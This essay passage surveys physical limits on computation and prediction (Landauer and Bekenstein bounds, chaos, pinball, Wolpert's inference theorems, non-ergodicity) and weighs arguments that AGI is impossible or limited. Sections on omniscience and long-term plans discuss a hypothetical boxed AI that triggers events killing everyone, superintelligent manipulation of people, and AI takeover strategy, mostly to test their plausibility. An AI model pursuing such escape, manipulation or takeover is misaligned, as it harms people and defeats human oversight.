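Existing quantum computers still make too many errors for most such simulations. De Raedt and colleagues mention a chip that adds four-bit numbers correctly only 70% to 80% of the time. In *Quantum Advantage*, a review of experiments said to outperform classical computers, Kshetrimayum, Jahromi and colleagues (2026) expect reliable general-purpose quantum computers to be years away. In 2023 an IBM team used a 127-qubit chip to simulate a model magnet. A full table of its amplitudes would be impossible to store, but other physicists soon simulated the experiment on ordinary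 computers with tensor networks.

Newer claims by D-Wave and Google were still under scrutiny when the review appeared in March 2026. Employees of Multiverse Computing, which sells software based on tensor networks, wrote the review, so they have a financial interest in classical simulation. A month later, *Tensor Networks with Belief Propagation Cannot Feasibly Simulate Google's Quantum Echoes Experiment* (2026) reported that one of the main tensor-network methods failed. Another classical method might still succeed.

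### Physical ceilings and the brain

The laws of physics limit any computer's speed, memory and energy use, whatever it is made of. Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, calculated how powerful a one-kilogram, one-litre "laptop" could be if these laws were the only constraint. A system with average energy *E* needs at least πℏ/2*E* to change from one state to another, fully distinguishable state, where ℏ is the reduced Planck constant. It can therefore perform at most 2*E*/πℏ operations per second. If the laptop put all the energy in its mass into computing, the limit would be about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Dividing the work among more processors would not raise this limit, because each would have less energy and run more slowly.

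The laptop could store about 2 × 10³¹ bits, but using its full capacity would require turning its matter into a plasma at hundreds of millions of degrees. Lloyd estimated that ordinary matter storing one bit on each atomic nucleus could still perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity lowers the laptop's speed limit by a factor of a thousand for parallel computation and a billion for serial computation, though both limits remain enormous.

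The Bekenstein bound limits the information in any region of space. A system with energy *E* that fits inside a sphere of radius *R* can contain at most

2π*ER* / (ℏ*c* ln 2) bits,

where *c* is the speed of light. For a brain with a mass of 1.4 kilograms and a radius of seven centimetres, this is about 2.5 × 10⁴² bits. The real figure must be far lower, since only black holes reach the bound. But any finite limit implies that a brain cannot store infinitely precise quantities, so its abilities cannot depend on them.

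Landauer's limit, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, concerns heat. Erasing a bit turns two possible states, 0 and 1, into one. The basic laws of physics never merge two states, so the difference between them has to survive somewhere, usually in the motion of nearby molecules. This releases heat of at least *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature above absolute zero. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the minimum is

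1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The brain uses about 20 watts, enough to erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. This is a limit on erasing, and Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that computers can in principle do any computation without erasing anything. In practice they have to erase bits to correct errors.

Estimates of how much computation the brain does vary widely. One common method starts from its roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. If each receives a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second, there are 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ events per second, but nobody knows how many computer operations it takes to reproduce what matters about each one. In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software,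 and unlikely that more than 10²¹ would be needed. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated about 10¹⁴ in 1998 by comparing the retina with computer-vision programs and scaling up to the whole brain.

The figures are much higher if the aim is to reproduce the brain's physical processes. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated 10¹⁸ operations per second for a simulation of spiking neurons and 10⁴³ for one that tracks individual molecules. By contrast, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human behaviour conveys only about 10 bits per second, roughly the information in fast typing, though the brain may do a great deal of computation to produce each bit of that output.

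The molecular estimate is more than 10²¹ times the number of erasures that the brain's energy supply allows. There is no evidence that the brain computes almost without erasing information. Unless it does, most of the simulation would reproduce molecular jostling that the brain cannot be using to process information. Whether any of the brain's abilities depend on quantum effects is a separate question that requires evidence from biology.

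The JUPITER supercomputer performs about a thousand times as many operations per second as Carlsmith thought would probably be enough to match the human brain, yet its memory can barely hold the state of 50 qubits. The computing resources needed to simulate matter exactly are therefore a poor guide to those needed for intelligence.

The same physical limits apply to brains and computers, and the human brain works within them on 20 watts. Supercomputers use megawatts, so engineers may find it hard to match the brain's efficiency, but it is physically possible, since the brain already does it.

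### The energy needed to simulate the Earth

Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, used these limits to assess the idea that we live in a computer simulation. He took the Bekenstein bound as the amount of information to store and calculated the energy cost from Landauer's limit at 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of the radiation that fills space. He considered three cases:

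| What the computer simulates | Smallest detail (metres) | Information (bits) | Energy to encode it (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible universe | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ | 8.9 × 10¹⁰¹ |
| Earth | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ | 2.6 × 10⁵² |
| Earth at low resolution | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ | 1.7 × 10⁵¹ | 4.3 × 10²⁸ |

The visible universe contains about 3 × 10⁷¹ joules, too little for a computer inside it to even begin a full simulation of a similar universe. Fully simulating the Earth would require converting into energy roughly the mass of a globular cluster, which contains hundreds of thousands of stars.

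The low-resolution Earth needs only as much energy as the Sun emits in two minutes, but it would run far too slowly. Vazza chose its resolution to match the most energetic neutrinos known to have crossed the planet. Following these neutrinos takes about 2 × 10³¹ time steps for each simulated second. The fastest computer he considered, a microscopic black hole, could perform about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations per second on each bit. Simulating one second on Earth would therefore take about 4 × 10¹³ seconds, or more than a million years.

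Some of the assumptions make these estimates too high. The Bekenstein bound gives the most information that anything of the Earth's size and mass could contain, which is far more than describing the actual Earth takes. The Earth has about 10⁵⁰ atoms, and specifying their arrangement and motion as precisely as quantum physics allows takes roughly ten bits per atom, or 10⁵¹ bits. That is about 10²⁴ times less than the figure for the full-resolution Earth. In addition, Landauer's limit applies to erasing information rather than storing it. Vazza acknowledges that reversible computing is possible, but points out that correcting errors would still require erasures.

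Even at the lower figure of 10⁵¹ bits, a memory that stores one bit per atom would need ten times as many atoms as the Earth has. So neither a machine built from ordinary matter on Earth nor a human brain could contain an exact model of the whole planet.

*Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, an essay that accompanied a published commentary on the paper by Edge and Brown (2026), objects that a simulated world would not need this much detail. In his original 2003 argument, which the essay quotes, Bostrom called simulating the universe down to the quantum level "obviously infeasible" without radically new physics. The simulation would only need to keep the simulated people from noticing anything wrong, so the computer could leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and fill in fine detail when someone looked through a microscope. According to the essay,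 Vazza replies that keeping many people's experiences consistent would soon require computation on the scale of his planet. Neither side calculates how much computation consistency would require.

An intelligent machine needs even less, because it can observe the real world. A robot crossing a room can look at the furniture, and it needs to know only roughly where the chairs are, not the position of every atom in them.

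### Systems without shortcuts

Even a machine with an exact model of part of the world might be unable to predict events there before they happen. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no quicker way to find its outcome than to carry out every step. The motion of a single planet around a star is reducible, because an astronomer can calculate where the planet will be in a million years without tracing every orbit in between.

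Wolfram's best-known candidate for an irreducible process is Rule 30, which acts on a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of two things is true: its left neighbour was 1, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour was 1. Starting from a single 1, the first four rows are:

- 1
- 111
- 11001
- 1101111

The middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1 and continues with no known pattern. People compute its millionth digit by running the rule step by step. Nobody has proved that this is necessary, and in 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for settling how much computation it takes to find a given digit.

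Wolfram claims that many natural systems, including the universe, are irreducible. In *The Slowdown Theorem*, Gorard (2018) describes this claim as a conjecture and tries to prove that irreducible physical systems exist. He uses an argument like Turing's, in which a computer runs a supposedly universal shortcut on its own physical system and then does the opposite of what the shortcut predicts.

Gorard's definition of irreducibility concerns the result for a single fixed input, so a program with that result stored in advance can print it immediately. The definition should instead cover a range of starting states. Computer scientists had already proved in 1965 that some problems of this more general kind have no substantially faster solution. But these proofs use specially constructed cases, so they don't show that weather, cells or brains are irreducible.

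Gorard also concludes that the hypothesis of a computable universe has no predictive power, since nobody could simulate the universe faster than it runs. That applies only to predicting everything at once. Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead because there are shortcuts for calculating the motions of the Sun, Earth and Moon. Even when the details have no shortcut, the averages may have one. Nobody can follow every molecule in a bicycle tyre, but a simple formula gives the tyre's pressure as it warms.

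If human thought is irreducible, nobody could work out in general what a person will conclude without going through something like the person's whole train of thought. The same would apply to a machine that thought in a similar way, so its developers would often have to run it to find out what it would do. This unpredictability would not make the machine harder to build. Irreducibility prevents skipping steps, but it doesn't limit how fast they happen. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times per second, while transistors can switch billions of times, so a machine that had to go through every step of an irreducible thought might still finish before a person would.

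## Limits on measurement and prediction

Predicting what a system will do requires knowing its present state as well as its rules. Nobody can measure the state of the world exactly, and in some systems even a tiny error soon makes a prediction useless. Several authors have concluded that this limits what any intelligence could achieve.

### Why nobody can fully know the present

According to Werner Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the more sharply defined a particle's position is, the less sharply defined its momentum (its mass times its velocity) must be. If Δ*x* and Δ*p* are the spreads of the two quantities, then

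Δ*x* Δ*p* ≥ ℏ/2,

where ℏ is the reduced Planck constant. Confining an electron to the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, makes its velocity uncertain by at least 580 kilometres per second. Better instruments would not help, because in standard quantum theory the electron has no sharper values to find. For heavy objects the effect is tiny. An 80-gram steel ball, located just as precisely, might drift by three thousandths of a millimetre over the age of the universe.

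The no-cloning theorem, proved in 1982, shows that no machine can copy an unknown quantum state. This limits measurement because measuring a qubit gives a single 0 or 1 and generally destroys the original amplitudes, so working them out takes many identical copies. To see why copying fails, suppose a machine correctly copies state 0 to produce 00 and state 1 to produce 11. Quantum theory is linear, so the machine turns a combination of 0 and 1 into the same combination of 00 and 11. If the qubit has equal amplitudes for 0 and 1, the resulting pair is entangled, with equal amplitudes for 00 and 11 and none for 01 or 10. Two true copies would have equal amplitudes for all four.

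Therefore, nobody can scan a brain, or anything else, down to its exact quantum state. But computers can copy files and cells can copy DNA, because neither needs to preserve an unknown quantum state. People also learn from one another without measuring the quantum states of each other's brains.

Ordinary instruments are much less precise than quantum mechanics allows. The best atomic clocks are accurate to about 18 digits, but a weather station thermometer gives three or four. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) lists other sources of error, such as rounding in the calculations, outside forces the forecaster has ignored, and theories nobody has tested under the conditions in question.

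### The prediction horizon

Small errors are often harmless. If a railway controller misjudges a train's position by a metre but knows its speed, the forecast will still be wrong by about a metre an hour later. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. A starting error of ε becomes roughly

ε e^(λ*t*)

after time *t*. The number λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast errors grow, and it is positive in a chaotic system. Let δ be the largest error that the forecaster can tolerate. The forecast stops being useful at the time *T* when the error reaches δ, so ε e^(λ*T*) = δ, which gives

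*T* = (1/λ) ln(δ/ε).

This is the prediction horizon. It grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision, so better measurement extends it slowly. If errors double every two days, λ is about 0.35 per day, and each tenfold improvement in precision adds about 6.6 days.

The formula assumes that errors of every size grow at the same rate. In the atmosphere, errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms, so finer measurements extend forecasts even less than the formula implies. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that there might be a fixed limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast, however fine the measurements. Heninger and Johnson put the limit at about ten days, after which they consider historical averages a better guide than simulations. Research on AI weather models has reopened the question of where the limit lies.

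The formula does not depend on the forecaster's intelligence. A more intelligent forecaster may get closer to the horizon by using better equations or combining measurements well, but more reasoning cannot supply the missing digits of the starting state.

### Twelve bounces

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates how long anyone could predict the path of a ball in a simplified pinball machine. The ball moves without friction among three round disks, each with a radius *R* of 2 centimetres, separated by gaps *L* of 5 centimetres.

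Imagine two balls travelling side by side towards a disk, a tiny distance *d* apart. They hit the curved surface at slightly different points, where its angle differs by at least *d*/*R*. Reflection doubles this difference, so the balls leave in directions that differ by at least 2*d*/*R*. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, they are at least

2*Ld*/*R* = 5*d*

apart. The uncertainty in the ball's position therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce. (This leaves out the balls' original separation and any difference in direction from earlier bounces. With those included, the factor for head-on bounces is nearly 7.)

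If the forecaster knows the starting position to within the width of an atom, the error after 12 bounces is

5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres ≈ 2.4 centimetres.

That is more than the radius of a disk, so the forecaster can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next disk squarely or miss it. Measuring the starting position ten times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 1.4 bounces (ln 10/ln 5). Predicting 24 bounces would require knowing the starting position to within about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ metres, thousands of times less than the width of a proton.

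Heninger attributes the atom-sized error to quantum mechanics, but a pinball is too heavy for quantum effects to cause an error that large. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, the uncertainty principle would allow a precision of roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres, enough to predict about 22 bounces if the error grows fivefold with each bounce. In practice, the roughness of the disks and the jostling of their atoms would ruin the prediction much earlier. Twelve bounces is a reasonable estimate of the most anyone could predict, and even 22 would take only a second or two.

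Heninger concludes that someone who cannot predict what will happen cannot plan a strategy that works consistently. His own account of professional pinball players counts against this. They play consistently well by keeping the ball out of the chaotic part of the table. They catch it with the flippers and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers.

### The case against omniscience

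Heninger and Johnson, writing for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, apply this reasoning to superintelligence. They define it as a system with arbitrarily large intelligence, memory and computing power that is still subject to the laws of physics. They question the common assumption that such a system would far outdo humans at almost everything, because people already do some tasks almost perfectly and other tasks are so hard that nobody could do them well. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives tic-tac-toe as an example of the first kind and pinball as an example of the second. Chess is neither trivial nor chaotic, and computers have played it better than the best humans since 1997.

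Many skills depend on foreseeing the results of one's actions. When those results depend on a chaotic system, extra intelligence soon brings little benefit. Heninger and Johnson accept that a forecaster can often predict a chaotic system's averages without predicting its details. But sometimes the averages also change unpredictably, or a tiny difference at the start determines which of several long-term patterns the system settles into.

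The argument works well against some stories about superintelligence. AI Impacts describes one in which an AI confined to a box makes a remark that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation, setting off a chain of events that ends with the AI killing everyone. No intelligence could plan such a chain, because the later events depend on details that nobody could foresee. AI Impacts acknowledges that few people's concerns about AI rest on stories like this.

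Heninger and Johnson also think chaos in the brain might make people harder to manipulate. AI Impacts estimates that even the most accurate possible copy of a brain would stop matching the original within about a second. If so, a superintelligence could not simulate a person and test different messages on the simulation. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, the version of the essay on the forum LessWrong, replies that many humans are already good at manipulating people without simulating them.

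#### Copying a brain and matching one

Chaos might also make AGI harder to build. One proposed route is whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular person's brain. To keep the computation manageable, engineers would leave out fine detail, perhaps representing each neuron by a few numbers. This works only if the effects of that detail average out. If neurons amplify small differences in their proteins, and the proteins amplify differences among atoms, no simplified model could track what that brain does. Heninger and Johnson regard the difficulty of emulation as an upper bound on the difficulty of AGI, so they think that if emulation is harder than expected, AGI is more likely to be extremely hard.

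The difficulty of emulating a brain is an upper bound on the difficulty of building AGI, so finding that emulation is harder doesn't mean AGI is harder. AGI would look harder only to someone whose main reason for expecting it was that engineers could copy a brain. An emulation also doesn't have to predict a particular brain to be intelligent. A copy of a mathematician's brain could have different thoughts from the original after one second and still be just as good at mathematics. The mathematician would also have had different thoughts if a few molecules had started in different places.

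AI Impacts suggests that an ordinary computer might be unable to reproduce abilities that depend on chaos amplifying quantum effects. Another commenter on the LessWrong version replies that people can do specific, improbable things, such as travelling to the Moon, and that there must be an orderly reason for this. Chaos adds nothing predictable to such abilities beyond what a random-number generator could provide. If brains use quantum randomness, for example to avoid getting stuck on one idea, a computer can use a random source for the same purpose. Showing that brains get something more from chaos would require evidence about how they work.

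### Long-term plans

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman make a related claim about planning in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They expect AI to surpass current human performance in software engineering, hacking and parts of science, and for the sake of argument they assume a system far better than all humans in many fields. But they deny that such a system would have a large advantage at strategies that take years to play out.

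Barak and Edelman argue that a sophisticated forecaster with plenty of data predicts near events much better than a simple rule of thumb does. All forecasts get worse as events get further away, until, at the prediction horizon, the best possible forecast is no better than the rule of thumb. They claim that economies and companies, like chaotic systems, are sensitive to small differences and become unpredictable at some point, though they do not claim that either is chaotic in the strict mathematical sense. They imagine two companies, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and expect the AI executive to have little advantage, if any.

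Barak and Edelman support this with scores from Swedish army entrance tests. The average doctor scored higher than roughly 88% of men, the average head of a company with at least 250 employees higher than 80%, and the average member of parliament higher than 76%. Yet the company heads earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman infer that quick information processing matters less in jobs with long horizons.

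AI Impacts offers another explanation, which is that running a company may also require charisma. If companies have to trade one quality against another, they will not always choose the cleverest candidate, even if intelligence helps. AI Impacts also distinguishes the skill a task requires from the benefit of additional intelligence. Long-term decisions may still require great skill, because good rules of thumb for unpredictable situations can be very hard to find. The Swedish figures describe differences between people, so they provide little evidence about a machine that could read every document in a company and compare the results of thousands of earlier decisions.

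A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objects that engineers and scientists need long-term plans too. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof, and the plan did not depend on anyone foreseeing the details. Another reader points out that an AI needs only one long-term strategy that gives it a decisive advantage, so it could gain that advantage even if most long-term strategies work poorly.

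Barak and Edelman make a separate argument about training. If each step of a task has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, only about 0.6% of attempts at a 100-step task will succeed, so a system rewarded only at the end has very little to learn from. This makes learning by trial and error difficult, but developers can reduce the difficulty by rewarding good intermediate steps, where they know how to recognise them.

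### Predicting the universe from inside

A forecaster who is part of the universe faces a limit that does not depend on chaos. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, noticed that observing, predicting and remembering have the same basic structure. In each case, someone sets up equipment to answer a question, and the equipment produces an answer. Wolpert calls anything with this structure an inference device, such as a thermometer together with the person who reads it, or a computer together with its programmer.

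To define it exactly, let *U* be the set of all possible histories of the universe, from beginning to end. A device is a pair of functions on *U*. The setup function *X* gives the device's configuration in each history, including the question it is considering. The conclusion function *Y* gives its answer, which is either yes or no, and both answers occur in some history. Let Γ be a quantity that the device might try to find out, such as whether the sky over Greenwich is clear or cloudy at noon. The device infers Γ if, for every possible value γ, there is a setup *x* such that

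in every history with *X* = *x*, the answer *Y* is "yes" exactly when Γ = γ.

This standard is easy to meet, because a device counts as inferring a quantity even if its setup produces the right answers by accident. Even so, every device fails to infer at least one quantity, its own answer. To infer it, the device would need a setup for the value "no" in which it answered "yes" exactly when it answered "no", which is impossible.

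The difficulty also affects questions about the outside world. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, considers a universe in which the present fully determines the future. The possible states of that universe in which the device is answering "yes" at eleven o'clock lead to a definite set of states at noon. At ten o'clock, the device is asked whether the universe at noon will be outside that set. If it answers "yes" at eleven, the universe will be inside the set, and if it answers "no", the universe will be outside it, so either answer is wrong.

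In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and the position of every object, and could therefore calculate the entire future. Wolpert's theorem shows that no such intellect inside the universe could correctly answer every question about it. Adding a second intellect to answer the questions the first cannot doesn't help, because the two together form a single intellect, which also has a question it can't answer correctly.

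Wolpert's second theorem is that two devices cannot each infer the other's answer if they are distinguishable, meaning that any setup of one is possible alongside any setup of the other. Suppose two such devices, Alice and Bob, could. Then some setup of Bob would correctly answer "Is Alice's answer yes?", and some setup of Alice would correctly answer "Is Bob's answer no?" Because the devices are distinguishable, both setups can occur together. Bob's answer must then be the same as Alice's, and Alice's must be the opposite of Bob's, which is impossible. So in any group of devices that are all distinguishable from one another, at most one can infer all the others.

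The proofs hold under any laws of physics because they rely only on the fact that a device's answers are part of the universe. They apply even in a finite universe without chaos or quantum uncertainty, and even to devices that could solve the halting problem or send signals faster than light. They also apply if a device's program contains the correct answer in advance, because they depend only on the answer the device finally gives.

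Because they are so general, the theorems also apply equally to machines and people. A human forecaster is a device too, like the mathematician Maria, who could not correctly type whether a program would finish. The second theorem doesn't rule out machines predicting people, because it allows one device to infer another as long as the second does not also infer the first.

The theorems are also compatible with a great deal of knowledge. Wolpert proved that for any given quantity, some possible device can infer it, and he noted that the limits are often irrelevant because people usually care about particular quantities, not all of them. A machine could design bridges and diagnose illnesses without needing to answer a question built to contradict it. In Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said that the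 basic limit had always seemed obvious to him, but that it was useful to spell out the assumptions.

### Can a machine know its own horizon?

Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, tries to combine chaos with Gödel's incompleteness theorem. He considers an agent with a reasoning system, a finite-precision predictor, and an internal model that partly describes both. He claims that such an agent cannot in general work out its own prediction horizon, the longest time for which its forecasts stay accurate to within a tolerance δ for every starting state.

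Ganguly argues that the agent would have to check its forecasts at every future time, and that this "relates to the halting problem". A proof would need to show how to turn any program into a chaotic environment whose prediction horizon reveals whether the program halts, but his proof sketch doesn't show this.

His own assumptions also make the check finite. He assumes that the error grows at least as fast as *C*ε e^(λ*t*), where *C* is a positive constant, so it must exceed δ by the time

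*T* = (1/λ) ln(δ/*C*ε).

If the agent knows the environment's rules and the possible starting states form a bounded region, it can test one time step after another until it finds an error larger than δ. The search must end because the assumption guarantees such an error. The method has difficulty only when the largest error exactly equals δ, which a slightly different tolerance avoids. An agent that doesn't know the environment's rules may be unable to calculate its horizon because it lacks information, not because the problem is undecidable.

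Ganguly also appeals to Gödel's second theorem, but a system that cannot prove its own consistency can still prove statements about the accuracy of its forecasts, especially over a limited period.

No algorithm can answer every question about the long-term behaviour of Moore's particle, so questions about how long forecasts stay accurate could also be undecidable in environments that are not guaranteed to be chaotic. People would face the same limit. In practice, weather forecasters find out how far ahead their forecasts are accurate by comparing old ones with what happened, and a machine could do the same.

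Ganguly suggests that the errors language models accumulate in long chains of reasoning may be another example of a finite prediction horizon, though he calls this illustrative rather than empirical. The comparison is weak because a reasoner can go back and check an earlier step, while a forecaster cannot recover digits nobody measured.

### Acting without full prediction

People deal with chaotic systems that they cannot predict. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* points out that people forecast the weather but also develop ways to handle whatever happens. For example, a builder knows that a house needs a roof without knowing which days next year will be wet. Another commenter says that a good adviser would likewise suggest plans that don't depend on impossible predictions.

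Feedback can also control a system that nobody can predict far ahead. Suppose a robot can measure the position of Heninger's pinball to within a tenth of a millimetre and nudge it equally precisely before each bounce. If errors grow fivefold, the ball is at most about half a millimetre off course when it reaches the next disk, where the robot corrects it again. The error stays that small even after 12,000 bounces. A comment on *You can't predict a game of pinball* gives the real example of hot plasma in experimental fusion reactors, which would escape within milliseconds if fast control systems did not keep adjusting the magnetic fields that hold it.

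A chaotic system's sensitivity even helps the controller, because small nudges have large effects. But control requires continual measurement and a way to intervene, and it ends when contact is lost. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Heninger and Johnson's essay adds that opponents who react quickly could cancel a small intervention before its effects grew. Feedback is therefore a poor defence of the story about the AI in the box, because that AI had to set events in motion with a single remark.

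Predicting averages may be enough when nobody can predict individual events. A casino cannot predict where a roulette ball will land, but on a wheel with a single zero it keeps, on average, about 2.7% of the money bet on red. After 10,000 equal bets, its chance of having lost money is below 1%. Car insurers make money in much the same way. This also weakens Barak and Edelman's case, since even a small advantage in each decision can add up to a large one over many decisions, provided the errors do not all point the same way.

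A limit on prediction is also little evidence of how far machines could surpass humans. Another commenter on the same essay objects that the essay merges two claims: that a superintelligence would not know everything, and that it would not be much better than humans. In the pinball example, someone who can judge the ball's position to within a millimetre can predict about two bounces, so a machine could do much better before reaching the 12-bounce limit. Heninger and Johnson themselves accept that there are undoubtedly many tasks at which machines could far outdo people.

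Limits on measurement may matter more for how quickly a machine could learn new things. A commenter on Heninger's post imagines a superintelligence that reads everything people have written about whether spinach causes some illness. It might narrow the range of estimates for the risk considerably, but if the existing studies are too small or too inaccurate, only new measurements could settle the question. However quickly a machine could think, it might therefore have to wait for experiments, as human researchers do.

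## The argument that complex systems cannot be modelled

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, combine limits on prediction with several other obstacles in a general argument that AGI is impossible. They first set it out at length in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025). Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate its central steps more formally and answer objections. In outline, they argue as follows:

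1. A complex system, the human organism in its surroundings, produces human intelligence.
2. Complex systems are not ergodic, which means roughly that averages over many cases can differ from what happens in a single case over time.
3. Mathematics can model such systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
4. Computers can run only mathematical models.
5. Therefore no computer can reproduce the behaviour that makes up general intelligence, and AGI is impossible.

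Under the book's definition of AGI, a machine must either match human intelligence or cope with problems in the human environment about as well as people do. This definition is not unusually demanding.

By "complex" they mean something more specific than "complicated". People can capture the behaviour of what they call a logic system, such as a clock or a computer, in explicit equations or rules. Complex systems have features that get in the way. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, lists the seven that the book describes:

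- The system's elements and boundaries change over time.
- Different kinds of element interact in different ways.
- Several of the basic physical forces act together.
- The system is not ergodic.
- An outside source of energy keeps it away from equilibrium.
- Its behaviour depends on its context.
- It is chaotic.

A conversation has at least some of these features, because each remark changes the context for the next one and the speakers' intentions shift as they talk. Landgrebe and Smith argue that a faster computer wouldn't help, because it would have no model to run.

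Rapaport points out that the book describes complex systems as those nobody can model well enough for reliable technology, which makes step 3 true almost by definition. If so, the difficult part is showing that brains are complex in this sense and that intelligence depends on whatever makes them complex.

### Why materialists might reject AGI

Landgrebe and Smith think that intelligence is entirely physical. They call their position "nomological monism" and describe it as a strict form of materialism. Unlike Penrose, they do not claim that the brain does something no Turing machine could do. They say that a computer could simulate a complex system if someone knew its equations, parameters and starting conditions, but that nobody can obtain them.

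(They also call processes that nobody can model "not computable", but in Turing's sense a process can be computable even if nobody ever finds the program.)

This is the basis of their answer to the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which implies that a universal computer could simulate a brain. In quantum mechanics, the state of an isolated system after time *t* is its starting state multiplied by

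*U*(*t*) = e^(−*iHt*/ℏ),

where *i* is the square root of −1 and *H*, the Hamiltonian, represents the energy of the system's particles and their interactions. If the principle is true, a universal quantum computer could calculate the result to any accuracy.

Landgrebe and Smith give three replies. First, the principle is only a conjecture, and physicists' models mostly fit artificial or highly idealised settings. Second, the calculation requires *H* and the starting state for roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and for the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody has such a model or could measure that state. Third, even an exact simulation would reproduce only one history of one brain and would not predict an open environment.

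The point about measurement is a good objection to copying a particular person's brain exactly, which the no-cloning theorem rules out anyway. But engineers need the exact starting state only to reproduce a particular brain. Intelligence can develop without anyone measuring that state, as it does in children. The equations are less of a problem, because physicists know the general form of *H* for atoms and molecules.

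The third reply contains a large concession. If engineers connected an exact simulation of a brain to a camera, a microphone and a suitable body, it would respond to events much as a person would. Like a person, it could not predict everything around it, but it would still be an AGI by the book's definition. So if the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle is true, a program with human intelligence exists. Landgrebe and Smith would then have to show that nobody could ever find that program or any other that is good enough.

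### A gamble that most players lose

A process is ergodic if its average over one long history equals its average over many parallel histories. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of a bottle of water in equilibrium. Over a long enough period, one molecule spends half its time in the upper half of the bottle, and at any moment about half the molecules are there. They say that heating or shaking the bottle makes the molecules' behaviour non-ergodic.

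They take a second example from the physicist Ole Peters. A player repeatedly bets their whole wealth on a fair coin. Heads multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average multiplier is

(1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05,

so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times their original wealth. That is a multiplier of √0.9 ≈ 0.949 per round, a loss of about 5%.

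Starting from £100, the gap widens quickly. The typical player in this table wins exactly half the rounds:

| Rounds | Average wealth | Typical player's wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | £110.25 | £90 |
| 10 | £163 | £59 |
| 100 | £13,150 | £0.52 |

After 100 rounds, about 86% of players have lost money, and a few very lucky ones account for nearly all of the average. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards. According to *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023), a program that maximises its expected reward in such a game may learn a strategy that loses money in the long run.

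The gamble is not ergodic, but two multipliers and a fair coin model it exactly. The model gives the average result, the typical result and the probability of each possible result. The change in the natural logarithm of the player's wealth each round is ergodic. A win adds about 0.405 and a loss subtracts about 0.511, so the average change is about −0.053 a round, both for one player over many rounds and for many players in one round.

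The model can also be used to find a winning strategy if players can choose how much to bet. If they bet a quarter of their wealth each round, their total wealth is multiplied by 1.125 or 0.9, and a typical player gains about 0.6% a round. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) describes an algorithm that learns from data how to transform its rewards, much as the logarithm does here. A program using the algorithm learned a winning strategy for a coin-toss game. The algorithm needs data from a run of results first, which limits where it can be used so far.

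Landgrebe and Smith warn that the gamble does not generalise to real complex systems, which they think lack its regularity. But if irregularity is what prevents modelling, showing that a system is non-ergodic does not show that nobody can model it. They would have to show that the human environment has too few regularities for a machine to use. It has many, including grammar, gravity and people's habits.

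### From non-ergodicity to distribution shift

Landgrebe and Smith have a more specific reason to think that non-ergodicity defeats machine learning. Developers train a system by reducing its average error on *n* examples:

(1/*n*) Σ loss(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*),

where *f*(*xᵢ*) is the system's answer to example *xᵢ*, *yᵢ* is the correct answer, and the loss measures the difference. A low average error on enough examples suggests a low error in use, provided that the examples and the later data come from the same distribution. When they come from different distributions, researchers call the difference distribution shift, and good results in training no longer guarantee anything.

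Landgrebe and Smith claim that a non-ergodic process produces such a shift, and that intelligence and its environment will therefore always do so. But a non-ergodic process does not always produce one. Imagine a machine that makes coins with every possible bias, from always tails to always heads, all equally likely. Someone picks a coin at random and tosses it repeatedly. Across many coins, half of all tosses land heads, but a coin with a 70% chance of heads will land heads 70% of the time however long the tossing continues. The process is therefore not ergodic. It is stationary, though, meaning that its statistics do not change over time, so next year's tosses will follow the same distribution as today's.

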